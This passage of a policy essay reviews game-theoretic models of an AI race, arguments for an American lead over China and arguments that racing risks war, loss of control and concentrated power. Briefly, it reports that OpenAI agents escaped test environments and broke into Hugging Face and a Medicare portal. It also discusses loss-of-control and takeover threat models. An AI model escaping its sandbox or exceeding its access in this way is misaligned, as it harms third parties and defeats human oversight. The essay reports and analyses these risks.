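At C = 1, racing is better whether the rival races or pauses, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 5, a state should copy its rival. At C = 10, it should pause whatever its rival does.

A fourth world, subversion, arises only when the race is unequal. Suppose the frontrunner would win 90% of the time if both followed the same policy, which requires a gap of about 0.22 at σ = 0.1. For C between about 1.0 and 3.7, the frontrunner pauses because it would still probably win, and the laggard races because doing so raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Above 3.7, both pause, and no other outcome is stable. A clear lead can therefore remove the need for trust, which supports the idea of a safety lead, a lead meant to be used for caution.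 At lower values of C, it tempts the laggard to race instead. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds back unless it catches up.

The thresholds at parity move a good deal when the inputs change:

| Case | Cooperation threshold | Unilateral threshold |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1, 15% risk from racing | 1.6 | 8.9 |
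| σ raised to 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| W lowered to 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Risk lowered to 5%, with a smaller gain in speed | 2.9 | 5.2 |
| Risk lowered to 5%, with the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |

More uncertainty makes cutting corners less likely to change the result, and a smaller advantage for the winner makes the result matter less, so both favour restraint. The last two rows differ because the model ties speed to danger, so a race with little risk also brings little speed. If racing could be both fast and fairly safe, a state would have to fear catastrophe far more before it paused.

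The two framings now look like different settings of the same model. Someone who holds the relative-advantage framing sets W close to 1 and thinks that C, or the risk from racing, is small. Someone who holds the absolute-harm framing sets C and the risk high enough that W hardly matters. Even the older model fits this description. If we rescale the payoffs so that catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, hostility becomes

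e = W/(1 + C)

When W = 1, e falls from 1 at C = 0 to 0.1 at C = 9. So e, which Armstrong and colleagues called hostility, measures how bad defeat is compared with catastrophe. Like Grieco's k, it is a single number that the case for taking a risk depends on.

### All or nothing

Roussel and colleagues describe a joint pause as a moratorium, but in their payoff function someone still builds superintelligence safely and wins, so the policy is closer to careful development. If a joint pause meant that nobody built anything and nobody gained, as in the LessWrong post, the cooperation threshold at a 15% risk would be about 5.7 instead of 1.6. A permanent ban is harder to justify by self-interest than a delay that ends in a safe system.

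They also allow only two policies, on the grounds that governments make coarse choices. Under public information, their game is the one Emery-Xu and colleagues studied, restricted to two levels of safety. The restriction matters because the unrestricted game always has exactly one stable outcome. At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both states in the unrestricted game settle at s = 0.2(1 + C), up to a maximum of 1.

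At C = 2, where the two-policy game allows a stable joint pause, each state would trim its safety a little to get ahead, and both would end at s = 0.6, with a 40% risk of catastrophe. At C = 5, where the two-policy game leaves a joint race possible, each would add caution until both had paused. The trust dilemma thus comes from the all-or-nothing choice. A treaty could bring the choice closer to all-or-nothing if inspectors could detect even small violations. Without such inspection, a pause might erode without either side deciding to abandon it.

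### A race already under way

Tan (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In this model, the first player to deploy AGI pays a sunk cost and takes the prize if the system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both players suffer the same disaster. Each player compares deploying with letting its rival deploy, and the expected loss from disaster is the same in both cases, so it cancels out of the comparison.

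Suppose deployment costs 1, the system is safe with probability 0.85, and a disaster would cost 20, so the expected cost of disaster is 3. A player gains by going first once the prize exceeds about 1.2, but deployment has a positive expected value only above about 4.7. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region". Raising the cost of a disaster to 40 extends the region to 8.2 but does not deter players, who still start to deploy at about 1.2.

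Tan's result differs from that of Roussel and colleagues because the models make different assumptions. Tan's player knows that if it waits, its rival will deploy with the same risk. Waiting therefore cannot prevent the disaster, and it gives the player no chance of winning later with a safer system. The RAND model gives the same result for a country whose rival has already accelerated. Fear of catastrophe can support an agreement, but it may do little to restrain a government that thinks its rival has already decided to go ahead.

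Beliefs about safety can make this worse. If a player thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 70%, and a disaster would lower its payoff by 20, then going first raises its expected payoff by an extra 20 × 0.2 = 4. Tan calls this the saviour premium. It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AI may be the most eager to build it first. Both players can have this incentive at once, though at most one can be right that its system is safer.

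Sharing the prize, by contrast, shrinks the suicide region. In the example where the harm from a disaster is set at 20, Tan's equations imply that the region disappears if the loser is guaranteed about 43% of the winnings. A promise that large would be hard to believe, especially from a country that had just gained a decisive strategic advantage.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed at any moment, from a full stop to a fixed maximum. Safety research advances at a steady rate, g, which is a fraction of that maximum. Disaster can happen only while the leading firm is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits.

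The result depends on an average rate of disaster during a race, on how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profits (α), and on how strongly its rival's progress lowers them (β). The firms cannot sustain permanent pacing if the disaster rate is below (1 − g)(α − β), and a race without end is not stable if the rate is above (1 − g)α. Between these limits, racing and pacing are both possible. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. In one example with a rate of 0.9, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps sprinting earns about 1.5% less than one that races from the start. If the rival would also slow down once it caught up, pacing is better for both.

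Faster safety research lowers both limits, so it makes AI safer and pacing easier to sustain. Secrecy makes pacing harder to sustain. In the middle range, pacing fails if firms can hide new models for long enough before release, because a cheater can then build a large lead before its rival responds. This result differs from the older model's finding that knowledge of rivals is dangerous because teams in that model make one choice and never react to one another. When restraint depends on each side responding to the other's moves, both need to see those moves.

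In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms count a disaster only as lost profit. Firms that also cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier. The model is about companies, although Fudenberg and Koh think it may also apply to the United States and China.

### Numbers that game theory cannot supply

None of this establishes the values of C, W or the risk from racing. Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. In one survey of more than 2,700 of them, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, while median estimates for extinction itself are often around 5%. These estimates cover the total danger from advanced AI, but the model's risk figure should cover only the extra danger from hurrying. The model also assumes that a paused project carries no risk. If pausing still carried a 5% risk and racing 15%, the cooperation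 threshold at parity would rise to about 2.0 and the unilateral threshold would fall to about 6.3.

They present σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all, but in the model one side always succeeds, and σ only affects which side does. A real chance that nobody could build it would lower the value of racing, and the thresholds don't account for this.

Each government acts on its own estimate of C, and these estimates may differ. Suppose that, at parity with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, one state puts C at 5 and the other at 1. The less worried state races whatever its rival does. The more worried one would have honoured a joint pause, but it will not pause alone, since 5 is below the unilateral threshold, so it races too. Persuading one government is therefore not enough unless its fear is extreme. The RAND report avoids this problem by assuming that both countries assess the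 risks alike. Roussel and colleagues argue from open letters, summits and opinion polls that the perceived cost is rising, but much of that evidence could equally reflect a belief that catastrophe has become more likely, which is a different variable.

The results also depend on which moves a model allows. In Root's model of the United States and China, which includes sabotage as an option, both countries choose sabotage when the game is played once, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry even less stable. Most of the simpler models also end when one competitor wins, although the loser might continue and build its own unsafe system.

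A state is not a single player either. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, which can always move resources from safety to speed. In practice, a company may keep much of the profit from a risk that falls on everyone, and a president who faces an election within four years may discount a disaster expected in ten. A country's conduct depends on the decision-maker's C, which may be much lower than the one its citizens would choose.

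## The strategic case for staying ahead

The race models leave open how much a winner would gain and how dangerous it is to hurry. Writers who want the United States to stay ahead of China answer both questions. They argue that powerful AI is near, that it will give whoever has it large and lasting power, that China will build it whatever America does, and that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would put it to worse use. They conclude that the United States and its allies must lead.

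Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known early version of this case in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, whose chapter on China is titled *The Free World Must Prevail*. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) develops the case through two scenarios. In one, Washington closes the gaps in its chip controls and stops Chinese firms from distilling American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does neither, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and Beijing quickly puts them to use at home and sells them cheaply abroad.

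Anthropic describes a contest on four fronts: the intelligence of a country's models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important but accepts that a country with slightly weaker models could come out ahead by adopting them faster.

### Is powerful AI near?

Aschenbrenner expected AGI as soon as 2027. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Events since then have favoured Aschenbrenner. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that models had gone from barely being able to program to writing most of the code at leading AI companies in only four years. Three months later, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that progress had sped up drastically since the summer because AI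 was helping to build its successors.

In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found the essay's forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about political coalitions. The rest of the argument depends much more on politics than on computing.

### Does a better model become military power?

Aschenbrenner's main analogy for a lead in superintelligence is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and Iraq at least 20,000. He attributes this result to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He reasons that if superintelligence packed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. Such a lead might even defeat nuclear deterrence by allowing a country to locate enemy submarines and produce thousands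 of interceptors for every missile. Amodei compares a three-year gap to Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) replies that "leading in AI" could mean leading in test scores, cyberattack, robotics, manufacturing or something else, and that different countries could lead in each. A country with a better model still needs factories, minerals and trained units to build and use drones. He thinks a lead matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, as it would if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems could not detect or repair.

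The Gulf War supports his point, since the coalition won with weapons it had already built and trained with. When Pruet and colleagues interviewed national security leaders for OpenAI, many called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared an army that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast with his jaw wired shut.

Cyberattacks are the strongest example in favor of staying ahead, because software can be deployed without building factories. Anthropic expects a government to field some new capabilities "in weeks, not years". Its Mythos Preview model, which it gave to selected partners in April 2026, can find software flaws and combine them into attacks without human help. With the model's help, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the CCP could have used it to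 attack systems before anyone had fixed them.

Some other advantages could appear suddenly. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps that an opponent can recognize only by thinking enough moves ahead. If one side's AI can plan just far enough to see these traps and the other's cannot, a small difference in ability lets the first side set traps that the second will miss. But the same researchers treat it as an open question whether even ten times as much computing power would let a country make scientific discoveries decisively faster. The evidence for a quick military advantage is good for cyberattack and speculative for nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, add that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks that an AI could attack.

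### Does a lead last?

Law professors Arbel and Tokson object to the word "race" because it implies a finish line. The space race had one, the Moon landing, but a country that builds a powerful model still has to keep competing. Anthropic agrees and calls the competition an ongoing contest for advantage.

The disagreement is about how fast knowledge spreads. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that reasons at length before answering. It revealed little about how o1 worked, but the release showed competitors that the approach was worth pursuing, and DeepSeek had a comparable model, R1, four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that racing ahead often speeds up rivals too.

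They admit that some leads have lasted for decades, notably in stealth aircraft and in the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories and on skills that are hard to write down. Anthropic replies that frontier AI depends on something similar, because a company with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements. It says China has stayed close through smuggled chips, rented foreign data centres and distillation, and it expects the gap to widen if Washington blocks them. That forecast depends on enforcement. Even if Washington blocked all three, a rival could still learn that a method works, as DeepSeek did from o1.

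Recent reports differ on whether Chinese AI models are catching up with American ones. Bloomberg Intelligence put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October the state newspaper China Daily put it at about 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). But *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in late November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. These figures can all be right, because two models may score almost the same on a test that is easy for both, even if one came out months earlier.

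A lead can also become more valuable without getting longer. If some ability doubles every eight months, a rival four months behind has about 70% of the leader's ability. If it doubles every two months, the same delay leaves the rival with 25%. Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improving AI would give anyone a durable advantage, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. They also expect rivals to catch up once their own systems begin to improve themselves, though that could be too late if the leader had already acted.

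Arbel and Tokson think the leader could win permanently only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research or threatening it into submission. Aschenbrenner proposes a milder approach, in which the United States would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of AI in exchange for accepting limits, as it did with nuclear technology. But he acknowledges that American military power would ultimately enforce the bargain. Anyone who relies on a brief lead to bring lasting safety has to say how much coercion they would accept.

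### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Aschenbrenner wrote that China would be a formidable competitor "if and when" the CCP recognised the importance of AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in May 2026, found little sign that it had. AI+, China's most comprehensive AI plan, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. It aims to spread AI through industry, lift the economy and help with an ageing population. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

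The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* points out that officials in Beijing do not fully control Chinese companies. These companies have much smaller budgets than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Even so, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents in the summer of 2026, and *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts dozens of strong Chinese developers against three American champions.

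The Chinese government can therefore emphasize adoption while its companies pursue frontier models, which it could later take over. This emphasis also gives China a good chance on Anthropic's second front, where having the best model matters less. However, it weakens the claim that China will build superintelligence regardless of what America does, because companies that learn from American breakthroughs would learn less if those breakthroughs came more slowly.

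American policy may also affect Chinese intentions. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that describing AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. Some anecdotal evidence supports this. When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, with a first line about a race for "global dominance", a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said that it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety measures. Still, American restraint would slow China only partly, if at all, because a government that feared falling behind might see a pause as its chance to catch up.

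### Would China use it worse?

A dictator with superintelligence could command robotic soldiers and police that would never join a coup or refuse to fire on a crowd. Aschenbrenner fears that such a regime would be permanent. Since nobody knows which values are right, he wants power to stay with societies that can notice their mistakes and change course, so his case doesn't depend on American values being better. Anthropic makes a similar argument from current practice, and this is the best-documented part of the case. Repression has always needed many human enforcers, and Chinese security agencies have already used facial recognition and mass data collection in Xinjiang to reduce that need.

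Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. In a US government test that used a common trick to bypass safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

These results concern misuse by customers, though, and provide little evidence about loss of control. The worst publicly known loss-of-control failures in 2026 were American. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and entered a non-public Australian Medicare portal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations of misbehaviour by its agents. Chinese laboratories may have had similar accidents without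 disclosing them, so it is uncertain which country's record is worse.

### From the premises to a policy

Even if every premise holds, trying to get far ahead could cause the war that a lead is meant to prevent. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. Bauschard thinks Beijing might instead conclude that its time to act is running out, and he cites a scenario in a 2025 FP Analytics report in which China moves against Taiwan or disrupts American AI before the advantage becomes durable.

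According to Pruet and colleagues, if AI brings its benefits gradually, the country that is behind would lose more by attacking than by waiting. If a breakthrough would suddenly give the leader control, attacking first looks more attractive. Pursuing a lead is therefore most dangerous under the assumption that makes it most valuable, which is that the lead would bring a sudden and decisive advantage.

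*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tries to separate these assumptions. Jake Sullivan, who was President Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, wrote the article for Foreign Affairs. They ask whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off for a time, whether rivals can easily copy breakthroughs, and whether China is racing for the frontier. The possible answers combine to give eight possible worlds.

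| AI progress | Copying | China | What Washington should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project and the tightest export controls; try for mutual restraint |
| Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Protect the lead, and slow down alone so that safety keeps up |
| Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively, build resilience, and work with China to keep AI from rogue actors |
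| Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Consider holding back, or use a short lead to strengthen defences |
| Levels off | Hard | Racing | Fund research steadily and push adoption at home and abroad |
| Levels off | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| Levels off | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad, perhaps by publishing safe versions |
| Levels off | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the default worldwide |

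Only the first row calls for anything like the all-out national project that Aschenbrenner's argument suggests, and even there Sullivan and Feldman would seek an agreement with China, though they expect it to be fragile. They advise governments to pick the world they think most likely and then check that their policies would not be disastrous in the others. Their three questions do not include whether anyone could control a superintelligence, which should be the first question for someone who holds the absolute-harm framing. They treat loss of control as a risk to manage in several of the worlds, and suggest that a later version might separate beneficial superintelligence from the dangerous kind.

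*America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, by RAND researchers Chorev and Predd (2025), also starts from uncertainty. It argues that the government should prepare for a crisis caused by a sudden advance in AI, whether or not it expects AGI soon, because leaders seldom choose their crises. The attacks of September 11 overturned President George W. Bush's plan to reduce American commitments abroad, and an AI crisis could upset a president's plans in the same way. Despite its title, the paper does not argue that Washington should assume the worst about China and race, and the preparation it recommends is useful under both framings.

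### A lead to spend on safety

In the argument for a safety lead, relative advantage is only a means of preventing absolute harm. Aschenbrenner makes this argument alongside the military one. He writes that in a close race neither side could risk being cautious, but a country with a comfortable lead could "cash in" part of it, for example by delaying six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were safe.

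He thinks a treaty is unlikely to achieve the same result. By the time both governments took AI seriously enough to fear it, they would also believe that a lag of a few months could become permanent, and each would expect the other to cheat.

If a leading country slows down until its rival catches up, it gains extra time for safety work equal to the length of its lead. Suppose it is six months ahead and drops to half speed while its rival advances at the leader's old pace. The rival catches up after 12 months. The leader would have covered the same ground in six months at full speed, so it has gained six months for safety work. The gain is the same at any other reduced speed. Aschenbrenner's six-month delay would therefore use up most or all of a lead of the size that recent estimates suggest. The extra "year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research would use up the whole of the 12 to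 24 months that Anthropic hopes to secure.

A slowdown gains the leader more time if the rival depends on the leader. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, since Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. If the rival in the example slowed to three-quarters speed, it would need 24 months to catch up, and the leader would gain 12 months instead of six.

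Theft has the opposite effect. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it overnight by stealing weights or research secrets. He nevertheless thinks the United States has room to slow down, because its larger supply of chips would let it regain lost ground, and because accidents have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months through failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. In the Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander similarly judged the effect of safety measures on the race so small that even its direction was uncertain.

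It is less clear who would decide to use the lead to slow down. No one company holds America's lead over China, and a laboratory that slows down alone may lose its place to another American one. *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Axios, 2026) reports that by September 2026 executives and researchers were asking governments, rivals and outside bodies to impose restraint on everyone. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic, whose chief executive proposed the slowdown, was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public.

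So far, leaders have mostly slowed down when something went wrong. Altman said the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, but a month later it described 2026 in a paper as a probable "breakaway opportunity" for American AI. In the better of the paper's two scenarios for 2028, the American lead is still growing, and the paper includes no point at which anyone should slow down. Trump treated the lead as a reason to keep going, and Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought Trump's instinct was right.

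The main weakness of the argument for a safety lead is that whoever holds the lead may be reluctant to use it for safety. A lead also brings profit, prestige and military security, and its holder gives up some of each by slowing down. The argument would be more convincing if its supporters said in advance how large a lead is enough, what evidence would trigger a slowdown and who could order one.

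### How the argument reached Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it aimed to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would help Chinese competitors.

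In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called for much more military spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted chip exports the next year. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and give its first builder lasting dominance. In November 2024, the congressional US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this proposal as part of a growing demand for government involvement.

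The Trump administration kept the idea of a race but redefined winning. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, wanted the world to run on American technology, a goal that favoured exports. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI was imminent. Companies also used the race to oppose regulation at home. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead.

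Many people who made the argument stood to gain from it. The data company Scale AI and the software company Palantir urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large defence contracts. Soon after his essay appeared, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. Anthropic would benefit if Washington stopped Chinese competitors from copying its models. The critics have interests too. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), also funded some of the think tanks that shaped the Biden administration's policy.

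None of this shows that the argument is false. Who profits from it does not affect whether stolen weights could erase a lead or whether Chinese models refuse fewer dangerous requests. The belief may also have led to the investment, since someone who sincerely expected an enormous build-out of data centres would want to invest in it. Commercial interests also favour opposite policies. Nvidia says that America wins by selling its chips to the world, while Anthropic says that America wins by withholding them from China. Even a single company's interest can be unclear, since a firm in first place might exaggerate the Chinese threat to avoid regulation or support a slowdown that kept its rivals behind.

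There is good reason to doubt a claim that outsiders cannot check when whoever makes it stands to gain from being believed. Outsiders could not check Altman's account of a Chinese Manhattan Project, and they cannot check a company's private estimates of its lead. The case for staying ahead is more credible where it rests on public evidence, such as evidence of repression in Xinjiang or of software that finds security flaws, than where it relies on predictions of Chinese intentions or on a promise to slow down later.

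## The strategic case that no winner is safe

The case for staying ahead assumes that the winner of an AI race would be safer than the loser. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman start from the relative-advantage framing and accept most of what supporters of a race believe, but argue that these beliefs count against racing. They reason that if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for, a race for it could start a war, end in loss of control, or destroy democracy in the winning country, and that winning would not remove these dangers.

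### How reasons to race become reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman grant two assumptions for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive strategic advantage. This requires a leap in capability too sudden for rivals to match or disrupt, and large enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival.

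#### War

On these assumptions, China would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. Chinese strategists already stress that stability depends on each side being able to hurt the other, and the project would end that. China might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the United States finished the project. A cyberattack, a conventional strike or even a small nuclear strike might look less risky than permanent submission, if Chinese leaders thought the war would stay limited.

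Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then, they argue, the United States would have no reason to race. The United States might keep its project secret, but the data centres, the electricity use and the movements of researchers would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but then the race would be close, and neither country would have time to spare for safety. Espionage doesn't solve the problem either. If China can steal the research, the American lead disappears, and if it can't, it has more reason to attack.

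Their answer about an unaware China is the weakest of these. It assumes that a government would race only to stop a rival that is already racing, but a government might also want a head start in case China began to race later, or might want to dominate. The prediction of war also requires China to recognise the danger in time. A more sudden arrival of superintelligence would give the winner a greater advantage but leave a rival less time to notice and attack.

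*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists. An attack might fail to destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over work that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself might alarm a government just as much.

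They also describe ways a race could cause a war that nobody planned. Governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count planes or missiles, so both sides might expect to win. A country that feared it was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch its nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. These dangers would exist even if a decisive advantage were impossible, as long as governments feared that a rival could gain one.

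#### Loss of control

A system that could defeat every army in the world could also defeat its maker's, so losing control of it would be catastrophic for the winner. This follows from the assumption that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that the same assumption makes loss of control more likely. To outrun every rival, including those with advanced AI, a system would have to improve extremely fast. Safety methods that worked on one version might fail on the next before researchers could replace them. This argument also assumes that fast progress makes control harder, and they do not estimate the risk. If control turned out to be easy, a terrible loss of control could still be very unlikely.

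Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons to think that speed makes control harder. First, if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before a more capable one replaces it. Second, much safety research consists of tests for dangerous behaviour, which are of little use if a developer is under too much competitive pressure to stop when a model fails. Better models could speed up safety research and make up for some of the lost time, but a developer in a close race would be tempted to use them to advance capability instead.

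#### Concentrated power

Even if the United States won and kept control of its system, the few people running it could use it against their own country, a danger that Cass-Beggs and da Mota also raise. Katzke and Futerman conclude that democracy would then depend on those people's goodwill.

This step assumes that only a few people would control the system. The danger would be smaller if several institutions had to authorise its use, or if the system refused unconstitutional orders as a soldier should. Katzke and Futerman think a hurried, secret project is unlikely to produce such a system, and doubt that any safeguard could restrain so much power.

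Even if the strategic case is right, a supporter of the race could reply that some chance of a free society is better than an almost certain dictatorship under China. This reply is weaker when we consider the dangers of war, losing control of AI and losing democracy together. A country with an 80% chance of getting past each danger in turn would have only about a 50% chance of getting past all three.

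### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman accept that a government might still have good reason to build superintelligence. In one of their examples, the United States thinks building it carries a 10% risk of losing control. If it holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which would be just as bad for the United States. A government that cared only about survival would go ahead. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10% would make holding back the better choice.

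They argue that such an agreement needs less trust than people suppose. In their payoff table, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these figures, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too.

However, the table makes holding back alone only slightly worse than a joint race, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that the loser would be at the winner's mercy. Suppose instead that being left behind is worth −20, and that a joint race gives each country an even chance of 2 or −20. A country would then need to be about 58% confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. The threshold from the table's original payoffs supports the claim that verification can be far from perfect, but reaching 58% confidence would require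 a good deal of evidence.

Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating without learning secrets that would weaken the country they inspect. This is easiest when the forbidden activity looks different from civilian activity, and when neither the economy nor the armed forces depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think that AI in general meets neither condition but that a superintelligence project meets both, because it would need unusually large data centres and nobody yet relies on its product. They admit that more efficient algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make a project harder to detect. It may also be hard to tell a superintelligence project from a company's ordinary work on its next commercial model, which requires the same kinds of chips and researchers.

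*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the paper, recommends that the United States and China begin by discussing the dangers and working out how to verify restraint. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might follow.

### Would the winner dominate?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum at first grant, as Katzke and Futerman do, that the winner would dominate its rivals, but they later dispute this. A very advanced AI might let a country dominate a rival that had only today's models, but not one whose models were slightly behind its own. On a numbered scale of capability, a country at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15, even though a lead of one level would not be enough at any point on the scale.

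A rival could stay close by stealing model weights, or it could sabotage a leader that was pulling away. AI that rapidly improved itself might still open a large gap, but it would also raise the chance that nobody controlled the leading system, and then no country would have the advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show how these arguments affect a government's choice by changing a payoff table in stages. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

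| A country's payoff if | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Winning may not bring domination | Cooperation brings benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the second column of numbers, a country still does better by racing, whatever its rival does. In the third, doubts about domination lower the payoff for racing alone, so a country whose rival shows restraint does equally well by racing or holding back. Only in the last column does it do better by holding back too. The table therefore makes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's conclusion depend heavily on whether winning brings domination. It need not, because a country that races alone could also lose control of its system, and lowering the payoff for that reason would have the same effect. They also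 set aside the possibility that human extinction would be much worse than domination by a rival. Including it would strengthen their case.

Rendall and colleagues leave the question of domination open. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), who argues that countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. But they note that people guessing what a superintelligence could do may be like gorillas guessing how humans might defeat them. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers' agreement about the dangers of a race is not independent support.

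Doubts that the winner could dominate everyone else weaken the case for racing, because they make winning less valuable and losing less frightening. They also weaken the argument that victory would destroy democracy, because that argument assumes the winning system could overpower everyone. They do less to reduce the danger of war, since a government may attack to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

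Some dangers would remain even if the winner could neither dominate others nor lose control of its AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Solving the alignment problem would directly address only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. The other four could still happen, perhaps long after the race was over: deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power from people to machines. Preventing them depends on laws, diplomacy and public debate, which are harder to speed up than AI research.

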